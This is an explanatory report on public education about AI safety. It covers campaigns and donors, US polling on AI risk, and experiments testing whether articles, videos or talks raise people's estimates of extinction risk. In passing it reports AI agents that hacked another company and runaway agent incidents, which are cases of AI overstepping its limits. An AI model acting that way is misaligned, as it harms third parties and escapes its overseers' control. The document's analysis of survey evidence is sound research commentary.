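# Public education about AI safety as a way to build support for safe development

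## What is public education about AI safety, and how is it meant to help?

Public education about AI safety explains the risks of advanced AI to people with no training in AI and no prior involvement in debates about its safety. AI safety means work to keep AI systems, above all the most capable ones, from causing serious harm. The risks range from lost jobs and chatbots that endanger children to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Charities, campaign groups and independent creators explain these risks in essays, websites, videos, films, songs and paid advertisements. Some of them only want to inform people, but the larger organisations mostly want the public to press governments and AI companies to go more slowly or more carefully.

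Several related activities can be confused with public education about AI safety. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, runs beginner courses that help people start working in AI safety, so its success can be judged by their careers. Courses in AI tools teach people to get better answers from a chatbot, and company training in responsible AI (a looser term for developing and using AI with care for safety, fairness and accountability) teaches staff to do their own jobs properly. Lobbyists talk to lawmakers directly and can work without involving the public.

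In practice, public education about AI safety overlaps with related activities. Urban (2015) wrote *The AI Revolution* for the general readers of a blog, and BlueDot now includes an audio version in the core readings for its courses. AI safety groups have approached Catherine Goetze, whose TikTok videos give tips on using AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The overlap with lobbying is the greatest. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, opens its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, with a headline about extinction and puts a "Take action" button just beneath it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, runs advertisements about human work and family life to rally support for regulation. The advertisements began in five American states, several of which were considering new AI laws at the time, as Hardin (2026)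 announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*.

*Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), a research review by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, lists five goals for science communication: to share the excitement of science, to build general appreciation of it, to inform a particular decision, to change opinions and behaviour, and to bring the views of diverse groups into a decision. AI safety educators mostly combine informing a decision with changing opinions. The review ties the goal of changing opinions to cases where the weight of evidence clearly shows that some choices have consequences for public health or safety, as with smoking. Experts are nowhere near that kind of agreement about the risk of human extinction from AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that most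 AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. An explanation of how an existing chatbot misbehaved in a test has stronger evidence behind it than a prediction of human extinction, though one video can easily include both.

### From blog essays to advertising campaigns

Urban published the first of his two essays on his blog, Wait But Why, on January 22, 2015. He used historical analogies to show why AI progress might speed up sharply, and how systems might then improve themselves from human level to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The first essay had 22,000 shares on social media by the time the second came out, according to *The AI Revolution*, an Effective Altruism Forum post named after the essay. The Future of Life Institute recommended both essays to lay readers in *Wait But Why*, a notice by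 Guan (2015). Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, thought they were probably among the most-read introductions to the topic since Ray Kurzweil's 2006 book. He generally agreed with them, but corrected and clarified some details.

Meanwhile, Rob Miles, a British YouTuber, built an audience for videos on the more technical side of the subject, and volunteers around him later created AISafety.info, a website that answers beginners' questions. For most of that decade, the large donations went to other work. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, rich technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on grants and nonprofits to convince elite institutions that existential risk deserved their attention, and the people who came through those programmes found work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

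Two public statements in 2023 gave educators something new to cite. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Lay readers could now weigh the list of signatories as well as the argument. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs...*, reported another open letter in October 2025, this time against the pursuit of superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute accompanied with a public poll.

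Advocacy groups began substantial spending on reaching the general public in 2025 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute launched a digital media accelerator, which had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and, according to its application form, planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI paid established YouTube channels, including Hank Green's SciShow, to cover the subject. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced creators, required them to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The advertising campaign that Hardin announced in February 2026 has a budget of up to $8 million. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety backed a campaign in which creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers asked their followers to sign a call for an international slowdown. The signatures were to go to legislators. It also ran a songwriting contest with $25,000 in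 prizes.

Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes what is probably the oddest of these ventures. In July 2026 nearly 60 content creators moved into a converted hotel in Berkeley, rent-free, on condition that each posted one short video a day. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations concerned with existential risk from AI, provided part of the money. The organisers insisted the videos could be about almost anything. They hoped some of the creators would win the trust of audiences AI researchers never reach, and that they could call on those creators later.

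Those educating the public about AI safety now include nonprofits with advertising budgets, creators on fellowships or sponsorship deals, and independents such as Urban who started out of curiosity. The Philadelphia Inquirer counts Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who gives through the philanthropy Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, among the AI safety movement's most influential donors. Both also invested early in Anthropic, which gives critics an obvious objection. The public also hears from the other side, as Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump back well-funded political committees that call the safety advocates "doomers".

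### From a viewer to a law

*Feel powerless about AI risk?*, an appeal from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, sets out the hope behind public education. It argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but do not yet treat the issue as extremely important. In its view, if they did, and governments knew it, politicians would act for fear of being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. A determined American government could then, it says, stop a race to superintelligence without much difficulty, since the race depends on a few thousand experts and on machines from a handful of factories.

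Public education about AI safety is meant to help through six steps. The material reaches a person, who understands it, changes a belief, gives the issue priority over others, and acts. Then a lawmaker or a company responds. People drop out at every step, and an example with made-up rates can illustrate how fast. Suppose a campaign aims a video at a million people and wants them to write to their representatives.

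| Step | Invented rate | Who is left |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign picks its audience | – | 1,000,000 people |
| The video reaches them, and they watch enough to follow it | 20% | 200,000 |
| They understand the main claim | 50% | 100,000 |
| They change a belief | 10% | 10,000 |
| They give the issue priority | 10% | 1,000 |
| They write to a representative | 10% | 100 |
| A representative responds (50 of them get two letters each) | 4% | 2 representatives |

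None of these rates looks absurd taken singly, and yet one person in ten thousand writes a letter. The gains multiply as well as the losses. Raise each of the first five rates by half and the hundred letters become about 760; raise only the reach by half, by buying more advertising, say, and they become 150. (A careful campaigner would also subtract the people who would have written anyway.)

Influence doesn't always follow the steps in the table. A changed belief may count even if the person who holds it never writes to anyone, because lawmakers can read polls. People also pass ideas on, and 80,000 Hours lists talking candidly to friends, family and colleagues first among its suggestions, on the grounds that people take their cues from those they trust. A frightening incident can make the issue a higher priority for millions who never saw a video. Still, the steps are useful for locating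 a failure. In November 2026, MIRI launched an advertising campaign about extinction, with plans for cinemas and outdoor sites in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, the forum user rcc (2026) complained that the film never defined superintelligence or explained why it would lead to extinction. In rcc's view, viewers already thought extinction was bad, and the film gave them no reason to connect it with the superintelligence they were supposed to oppose. Another user replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea. The two disagree about which steps the audience had taken before the film began, and only evidence about that audience can settle it.

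### The information deficit model

The first half of the chain resembles the information deficit model, which holds that people disagree with experts because they lack facts, and that supplying the facts will bring agreement. The model took shape after surveys in the 1980s found that Americans and Europeans knew little textbook science. Scientists and governments had already been worrying that the public was growing more sceptical, and the model gave them the comfortable explanation that people feared nuclear power or genetic engineering because they did not understand it.

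If the model were right, people who know more science should think better of it. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, tested this on the raw data of 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries, carried out between 1989 and 2004. The surveys contained short factual quizzes (do lasers work by focusing sound waves?) as well as questions about attitudes. For each pairing of a quiz with an attitude scale the researchers fitted the same equation:

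attitude = b₀ + b₁ × knowledge + b₂ × gender + b₃ × age + b₄ × education + error

The standardised b₁ measures how many standard deviations more favourable a person's attitude is for each standard deviation of extra knowledge, among people of the same gender, age and education. The researchers then used a meta-analysis to combine 499 such estimates statistically into one.

The pooled figure was small, at 0.08, but it held up across countries and years, so the researchers called the relationship "shallow but broad". The relationship also depended heavily on the topic. General science knowledge predicted general attitudes to science at 0.14, but had practically no relationship with attitudes to genetically modified food and a slightly negative one with attitudes to environmental science. Knowledge of biology and genetics predicted attitudes to modified food better than general knowledge did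 (about 0.07, adding up the terms of the researchers' model). Relevant knowledge therefore seems to matter more than general science knowledge, though its effect is still small.

*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found much the same with much wider coverage, using a 2018 survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries. Its equivalent of the earlier 0.14 was 0.158, and people who knew more about science thought better of it in every country except Morocco. The precise figure deserves little weight because the knowledge scale was crude (one of its three questions asked whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine). The paper also cites earlier work on contested topics, in which the link disappears or reverses within some groups, such as conservatives or religious people.

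Neither study can show whether teaching people changes their attitudes. People who already like science may learn more of it, and Allum and colleagues expressly avoided a causal claim. A wider set of findings turned the field against the deficit model. The National Academies state flatly that the model is wrong about what audiences need, because people may already understand what scientists know and still disagree or act differently. People also weigh their goals, needs and values, so more facts may help but are often not enough.

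The deficit model is an awkward fit for AI safety. Its proponents expected knowledge to reassure people, whereas AI safety educators expect it to alarm them. The educators could be right, since Sturgis and colleagues cite a study of biofuels in which people who knew more about the science saw more risk. But the model also assumes that experts share a view the public can come to accept, and experts are split on the risk of extinction. I would not use 0.08 or 0.14 to predict the effect of a video about superintelligence, but these figures are a reason not to assume that viewers who understand the video will agree with it.

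### How researchers measure an effect

Researchers mostly use one of two designs to find out whether a video changes beliefs. In one, the survey experiment, they randomly assign people to different texts or videos and compare their answers afterwards. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ only in what they saw. If 50% of those who watched a video about AI risk favour a new law, against 44% of those who watched one about gardening, the video's effect is about six percentage points, give or take sampling error. One weakness is that the participants agreed to watch, while many would have scrolled past the video at home. Another is that a survey taken minutes later doesn't show what they will think in a month.

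In a pre-post study, researchers ask the same people the same questions before and after they see something, often without a comparison group. These studies are cheap enough that a website can run one on its own readers. But the measured change also includes the effects of anything else that happened in between, such as news, and of some respondents giving the answer they think the researcher wants. The National Academies asked for more randomised field experiments, in which people are assigned at random but see the message in ordinary life. They also found little information on how science communication affects policy decisions, so the last step, from public education to policy, has the least research behind it.

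Both designs can measure belief but miss salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. In the autumn of 2026, the pollster David Shor found that 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but the same voters ranked AI 22nd out of 39 issues in importance, roughly level with crime (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*). AI ranked this low even after a week of heavy news in which, by Shor's measure, its salience rose as much as in the whole previous year. Almost any video would have looked persuasive in a pre-post study that spanned that week.

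## What does the public already think about AI risk?

Most US voters already accept the broad claim that AI safety educators want to teach. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos surveyed registered voters from September 30 to October 5, 2026, and 62% said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. According to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, 57% also thought the Trump administration was taking AI risks too lightly or ignoring them, and 54% thought the same of Congress.

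Other pollsters found a similar mood. AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and only 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely to say "too quickly" (76%) than Republicans (54%). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Even before that summer's incidents with runaway AI agents, nearly eight in ten of the 1,002 registered voters Fox News (2026) polled from May 15 to 18 said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. All four polls came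 before the midterm elections of November 3.

### The steady 62%

Roughly the same share of voters had given Reuters and Ipsos that answer in August 2025. In May 2023, the same pollsters asked 4,415 adults a similar question about a threat to civilisation, and 61% agreed, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023) reports that 22% disagreed and 17% were undecided.

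Between August 2025 and October 2026, campaigners published the open letter against superintelligence, launched the Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign and sponsored YouTube videos. In the same period, OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked another company, and a researcher left Anthropic over the danger of extinction. The public noticed at least some of this. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*, in The Straits Times, reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

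The wording of the question may explain part of the stability. Voters were asked only whether a disaster could happen, so someone who went from thinking it conceivable to expecting it within ten years would give the same answer both times. Sampling error can also hide a modest change, since two polls of 1,000 people each would probably miss a real rise of three points. President Trump also argued the other way, calling the warnings a hoax. The campaigns may have prevented a fall or had no effect, and two polls without a comparison group can't show which.

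The flat line does weaken the idea that Americans mainly need to hear that AI could be dangerous. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) shows that in August 2025, before the advertising campaign began, 67% already said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. Educators who pay to spread that message will mostly reach people who already agree with it. Those people may still not know why an AI system would get out of control, or what anyone could do about it.

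Some other attitudes did change. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to an earlier Quinnipiac poll reported in Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The share was 53% in September, so the rise came before the summer's incidents and they did not add to it.

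### AI among other issues, and extinction among worries about AI

Public opinion about AI has changed most in how high a priority people give it. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tracks how many Americans put AI among the five issues they most want the president and Congress to focus on. The share was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. In October, AI was level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%), which fits well with Shor's ranking.

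Ten of those fourteen points came after August, in weeks full of news about hacking agents and worried researchers. That timing suggests the news had more effect than the advertising, which had been running since February. But the two overlapped, and a poll can't separate their effects.

Some of the people who put AI in their top five may be thinking about a local data centre rather than extinction. In October 2026, a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Opponents in Georgia gave The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reasons such as water, electricity and the quality of life nearby.

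Extinction came last when the ABC pollsters asked about five possible consequences of AI's growth. Americans saw a "high risk" of:

- AI hacking secure computer systems (73%)
- the loss of many jobs (65%)
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%)
- greater economic inequality (54%)
- human extinction (33%).

People also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents doing harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order in a September poll of 2,051 adults, though most of them also worried about AI acting on its own.

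Loss of control ranks much higher when people are asked what the government should do. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only around half gave that importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Boston 25 News carried an interview with one respondent, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. His first concern was a line of self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night, and he then brought up *The Terminator*. People like Theusch may not separate jobs from loss of control, even if educators treat them as rival subjects.

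### How wording moves the figures

The share of Americans who fear that AI threatens humanity depends heavily on how pollsters ask, and three polls from 2023 asked in different ways. YouGov, an online polling company, put an unusually blunt question to 20,810 adults. Quinnipiac offered 1,819 adults a choice between threat and help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* covered a poll that asked 1,001 registered voters about a threat at any time in the future.

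| What people agreed with | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | The Hill, 2023 | 76% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival | Shor, autumn 2026 | 64% |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | Reuters, October 2026 | 62% |
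| AI will threaten humanity (rather than help it) | The Hill, May 2023 | 54% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | YouGov, 2023 | 46% |
| High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 33% |

The polls behind the 73% and 33% figures were taken only weeks apart. More people agree when a question says "could" than when it says "will", and fewer still agree when it says "high risk". The gap is smaller among the strongest answers. Quinnipiac's 73% consists of 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned, and that 38% is close to the third of Americans who told the ABC pollsters that the risk of extinction was high. These results suggest that about one American in three takes extinction seriously, another third accept it as a possibility when asked, and the rest are not worried or not sure. Campaigners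 who quote the largest figure are counting the middle group as convinced.

Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while almost a third were unsure or didn't answer. When Quinnipiac gave people four options on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety and 47% wanted them to slow down, so 77% favored some kind of restraint.

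Loaded wording may affect polls on AI safety less than one might expect. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that campaigns for caution, asked voters to choose between moving as fast as possible and a careful approach that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. The wording strongly favored caution, and three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. But when Reuters and Ipsos offered a plainer choice in September 2026, between developing AI safely and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73% still chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead.

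### The kinds of regulation people prefer

Fox News found an even wider margin in May 2026, when 80% of voters wanted regulation to put the public interest first and 19% wanted it to put innovation first. Such questions cover one issue at a time, but a real law combines several features. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested combinations with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals that differ in several features at once and researchers estimate how much each feature affects their choices. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Every proposal had an aim (people's safety or technological innovation), an author (government authorities or technology firms) and a level (national or international). Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

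People chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often when it aimed at safety. Proposals gained only about three points for involving government rather than firms, and about three for being international rather than national. The 12 points somewhat understate the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, so people couldn't choose between aims there. Where the aims differed, the result implies a split of roughly 60 to 40 in favor of safety. That is still a clear preference, though much weaker than 80 to 19, and it is probably a better guide to public support once a bill includes other provisions.

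The countries differed more on who should regulate than on what for:

| Country | Safety or innovation? | Government or firms? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
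| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |

Chinese respondents leaned towards safety, but by too little to rule out chance. They nonetheless joined the British and the Americans in agreeing most strongly that AI requires regulation at all; support was lowest, though still substantial, in India and South Africa. (The researchers recruited from online panels, which leave out people who are offline, and that probably matters most in those two countries.)

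Support for international rules is lowest in the two countries with the most powerful AI industries, which is awkward for campaigners who want an international slowdown. Fox News found American voters almost evenly split, with 51% for coordinating with other countries and 49% for acting alone. The split was partisan, with six in ten Democrats on one side and six in ten Republicans on the other.

Americans agree much more about domestic rules, and they tend to choose a middle course. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. This figure is more informative than the 91% who thought guardrails important, because the question mentioned a drawback. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to both no regulation and a ban. AIPI wants that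 result, and people are more likely to pick a moderate option when it is offered between two extremes. But Quinnipiac and CBS News, which have no such stake, also found more people in favour of slowing down than of stopping.

Americans are less sure who should regulate AI. When Navigator Research let people name up to three regulators they trusted, 48% chose independent experts outside government and industry, 33% a new federal agency, 21% AI companies, and 21% an international organisation. Neither political party has a clear lead in trust. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

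The people most worried about AI aren't always the most likely to want it regulated. In the ABC poll, Americans under 30 were the most likely to say AI is bad for society (65%, against 53% of people aged 40 and over). But in the Fox News poll, 69% of voters under 30 saw regulation as urgent, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over.

### Do people who know more worry more?

Lundgren and Tallberg gave people a three-question quiz about AI, with answers such as "deepfakes" and "Anthropic", and classed them as knowledgeable if they got every answer right. Those people supported regulation more than others of the same age, education and income who thought AI was equally risky. This is encouraging for educators, but it doesn't show whether knowledgeable people see more risk from AI. Recognising the name of an AI company also takes much less knowledge than understanding why a system might resist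 control.

People who use AI often are more hopeful about it than those who rarely or never do, but most still want more regulation. Among frequent users, 40% told Navigator Research they were more hopeful than anxious about AI, and 26% were more anxious. Among people who use it rarely or never, 11% were more hopeful and 58% more anxious. But 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, close to the 66% of all Americans who did. Julie Durham, a 60-year-old Republican in Georgia who jokingly calls ChatGPT her boyfriend, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that she wanted both the government and the companies held to account.

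Americans became more pessimistic about AI as more of them used it. More than half were using AI for research in March 2026, up from 37% a year earlier, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. Over the same year, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by eleven points. New users may have already had doubts when they started, or the same events may have made users and non-users alike more pessimistic. Pollsters can't tell which because they interview different people each time.

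In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, using a statistical model that maps which answers depend on which others. People who were interested in AI and looked for information about it were more likely to have heard of the European Union's planned AI rules. Support for legal limits depended much more on people's politics and whether they thought those rules adequate. However, Lundgren and Tallberg, who asked different questions and used later data, found that ideology made no difference. The researchers in the German study allowed exposure to information to influence attitudes but not the reverse, so their model could not have shown that people read about AI because they were already worried.

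## Does explaining AI risk change people's minds?

In most studies, people rate the risk from AI as more serious immediately after reading an article, watching a video or hearing a talk about it. Where researchers asked for a probability, the average rise ranged from about one to about eight percentage points. Most of the studies have weaknesses that probably make the change look larger than it is.

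### The first studies of news articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, began testing the effect of news coverage in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. It recruited 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It split them into ten groups of 50, and each group read or watched one item about AI and human extinction.

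Both before and after, participants named three events that might cause human extinction within a century, in order of probability, and estimated the chance that AI would cause it. According to *Paper Summary*, the Observatory's account of this round, an average of 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up. The average estimated chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

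The 40% is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who had just read an article about AI and extinction could list AI as a possible cause simply by remembering the article. About 7% had listed it beforehand, so more than half of the participants must have left it off even after reading. The 6.8-point rise in the average estimate is better evidence, because it also accounts for people who became less worried.

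In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items. The average estimate rose by about four points for a Fox News article and by 11 for an essay in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. For some items, including those from CNN and Fox News, the median moved much less than the mean, so a few people with large jumps may account for much of the average increase.

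Opinion was also changing quickly without the researchers' intervention. Between the two rounds, the share of people who listed AI before seeing anything rose from 6.9% to 12.3% in four months. The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but it is 78%. Media coverage of ChatGPT may explain the rise, but the second round had no Dutch participants, so the different mix of countries may also have contributed.

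One reader of *Paper Summary* advised against drawing conclusions about the public without reweighting the sample, which came from Prolific. People on Prolific are more liberal and better educated than Americans in general, and by this reader's figures 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

### Asking people whether they have changed

Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, took a more direct approach and asked people whether a text had changed their views. Wilson ran this pilot as a project for a BlueDot Impact course. Twenty of the 100 American participants were friends and family, and the other 80 came from Prolific at a total cost of $125.71. Each person read one of four texts, chosen at random:

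- a summary of expert opinion
- an explanation of why AI systems may take their goals too literally
- an analogy about an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company
- a story about a gradual loss of control.

People spent an average of three minutes on all this, including the time they took to answer two questions and enter their payment details. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 21% said "much more". For federal regulation, 80% said they had become more supportive. (Wilson also gives this figure as 81%, but the detailed results add up to 80%.)

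Participants in the pilot had not stated an opinion before reading, so they had to recall what they had thought three minutes earlier, compare it with what they thought now, and decide whether the text was responsible for any difference. It is much easier to say that the text made an impression. The answer options also favored reports of greater concern, offering three degrees of "more concerned" but only one "less concerned". Because everyone read something alarming, the pilot can't show how many would have reported a change after reading about something else.

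Wilson nevertheless treats it as definitively shown that short explanations can influence people, and cites an effect size, Cohen's f, of 0.228 as evidence of a moderate impact on concern. This is a mistake. Cohen's f measures how much the four texts differed from one another, and it follows directly from Wilson's test for such differences:

f = √(F × 3 / 96) = √(1.67 × 3 / 96) = 0.228

The test compared four texts, with 100 readers in total, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.179). The estimated difference of 0.228 may therefore not be real. The test also did not measure the effect of reading any of the texts compared with reading none.

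### The Harvard book talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard event on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys.

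For the main question, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

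The median moved so far because the answer ranges are wide. The median of 89 estimates is the 45th from the lowest, and here it can be 50% or 70% but nothing in between. If 44 people are already above 60%, one more person crossing that line moves the median by 20 points. The six-point rise in the mean is a much better summary of how the group's estimates changed.

People who knew less about the subject moved more:

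| How much people had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Same | Lowered it | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

One explanation is that the better-informed had already heard the arguments and made up their minds. Another is that Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when people surprised by the talk might have decided that they had known only "a little". That alone would produce some of the pattern. The fall among experts comes from two people.

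Before the event, newcomers' estimates did not differ significantly from those of people who knew the subject well. Afterwards, the newcomers' estimates were higher. If newcomers who read more come to think like the better-informed group, part of their shift will disappear.

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. The ratio covers only the 35 people who changed their answer, of whom 29 went up and six went down, and compares that split with what a fair coin would produce. Among people who had heard "a little", nine went up and none went down. Their ratio is 512 to 1, because a fair coin has a 1 in 512 chance of landing heads nine times in a row. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the shift, but an audience that wanted to please the speaker could produce the same ratios.

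The result also doesn't carry over to the general public, because the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book about extinction. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience may have been easier to persuade than people who see the argument in an advertisement, because they came to listen, or harder, because they were already closer to agreeing. About half the audience is also missing from the results. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed.

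The event had no control group, such as people who answered the same two surveys before and after a talk on another subject. News is unlikely to have changed anyone's mind within the hour, but a control group would have shown how much answers change simply because people are asked twice.

### Demand effects and random answers

Everyone in the Harvard audience knew what Soares hoped they would conclude, and some may have answered to please him, which researchers call a demand effect. People who answer the same question before and after reading an alarming article can also guess the study's purpose. Kestin and Soares accept that their audience may have felt this pressure, though they think the anonymous survey reduced it somewhat.

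*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal American poll run in 2024 by AI Impacts, a research group. Each person estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, then read one of eleven short arguments and gave a second estimate.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. The pollsters introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only about how AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, and it did better at raising estimates than two of the real arguments. The ranking is rough, with only about 45 people per argument, but the decoy's results are a reason not to take small shifts at face value.

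The real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 points. Across the whole poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. If AI Impacts had counted only the increases, as the Observatory did with its lists, it would have reported that one in five people had become more aware of the danger. Some of the changes were probably accidental, since people who answered with a slider moved more in both directions, and it is hard to set a slider to the same position twice.

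Still, demand effects and noise probably don't explain everything. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI chatbot argued with people who believed conspiracy theories, and researchers measured their belief before and after. In one version, the chatbot was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. People could presumably tell just as easily what answer was expected, so a pure demand effect should have persisted, but this version did far worse than all the others. The effect also stayed about the same size when people first rated their belief at a different point. A before-and-after change can therefore be genuine, at least when people receive good evidence.

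Outside a study, people also hear counterarguments. In the first, smaller round of its survey, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates of the risk, seven raised them, and twelve didn't change them. After the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports a similar result from a much larger experiment, with 2,167 people. Hearing about the scientific consensus raised people's estimate of agreement among experts by about 20 points, but a message disputing the consensus cancelled the gain. Inoculation, psychologists' term for warning people in advance about politically motivated misinformation, helped preserve the gain.

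The Harvard audience heard counterarguments and still became more worried, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them, which an advertisement can't do. AI companies and their allies now pay for their own messages, so results from people who saw only one side probably overstate how well a campaign would work.

### Tests with a comparison group

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) used a proper control group and far more people. Its three experiments in 2024 had 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific but balanced for ideology and gender. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news items that presented AI as an existential threat. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real news items in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in writing would not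 affect the results. The control group read no headlines.

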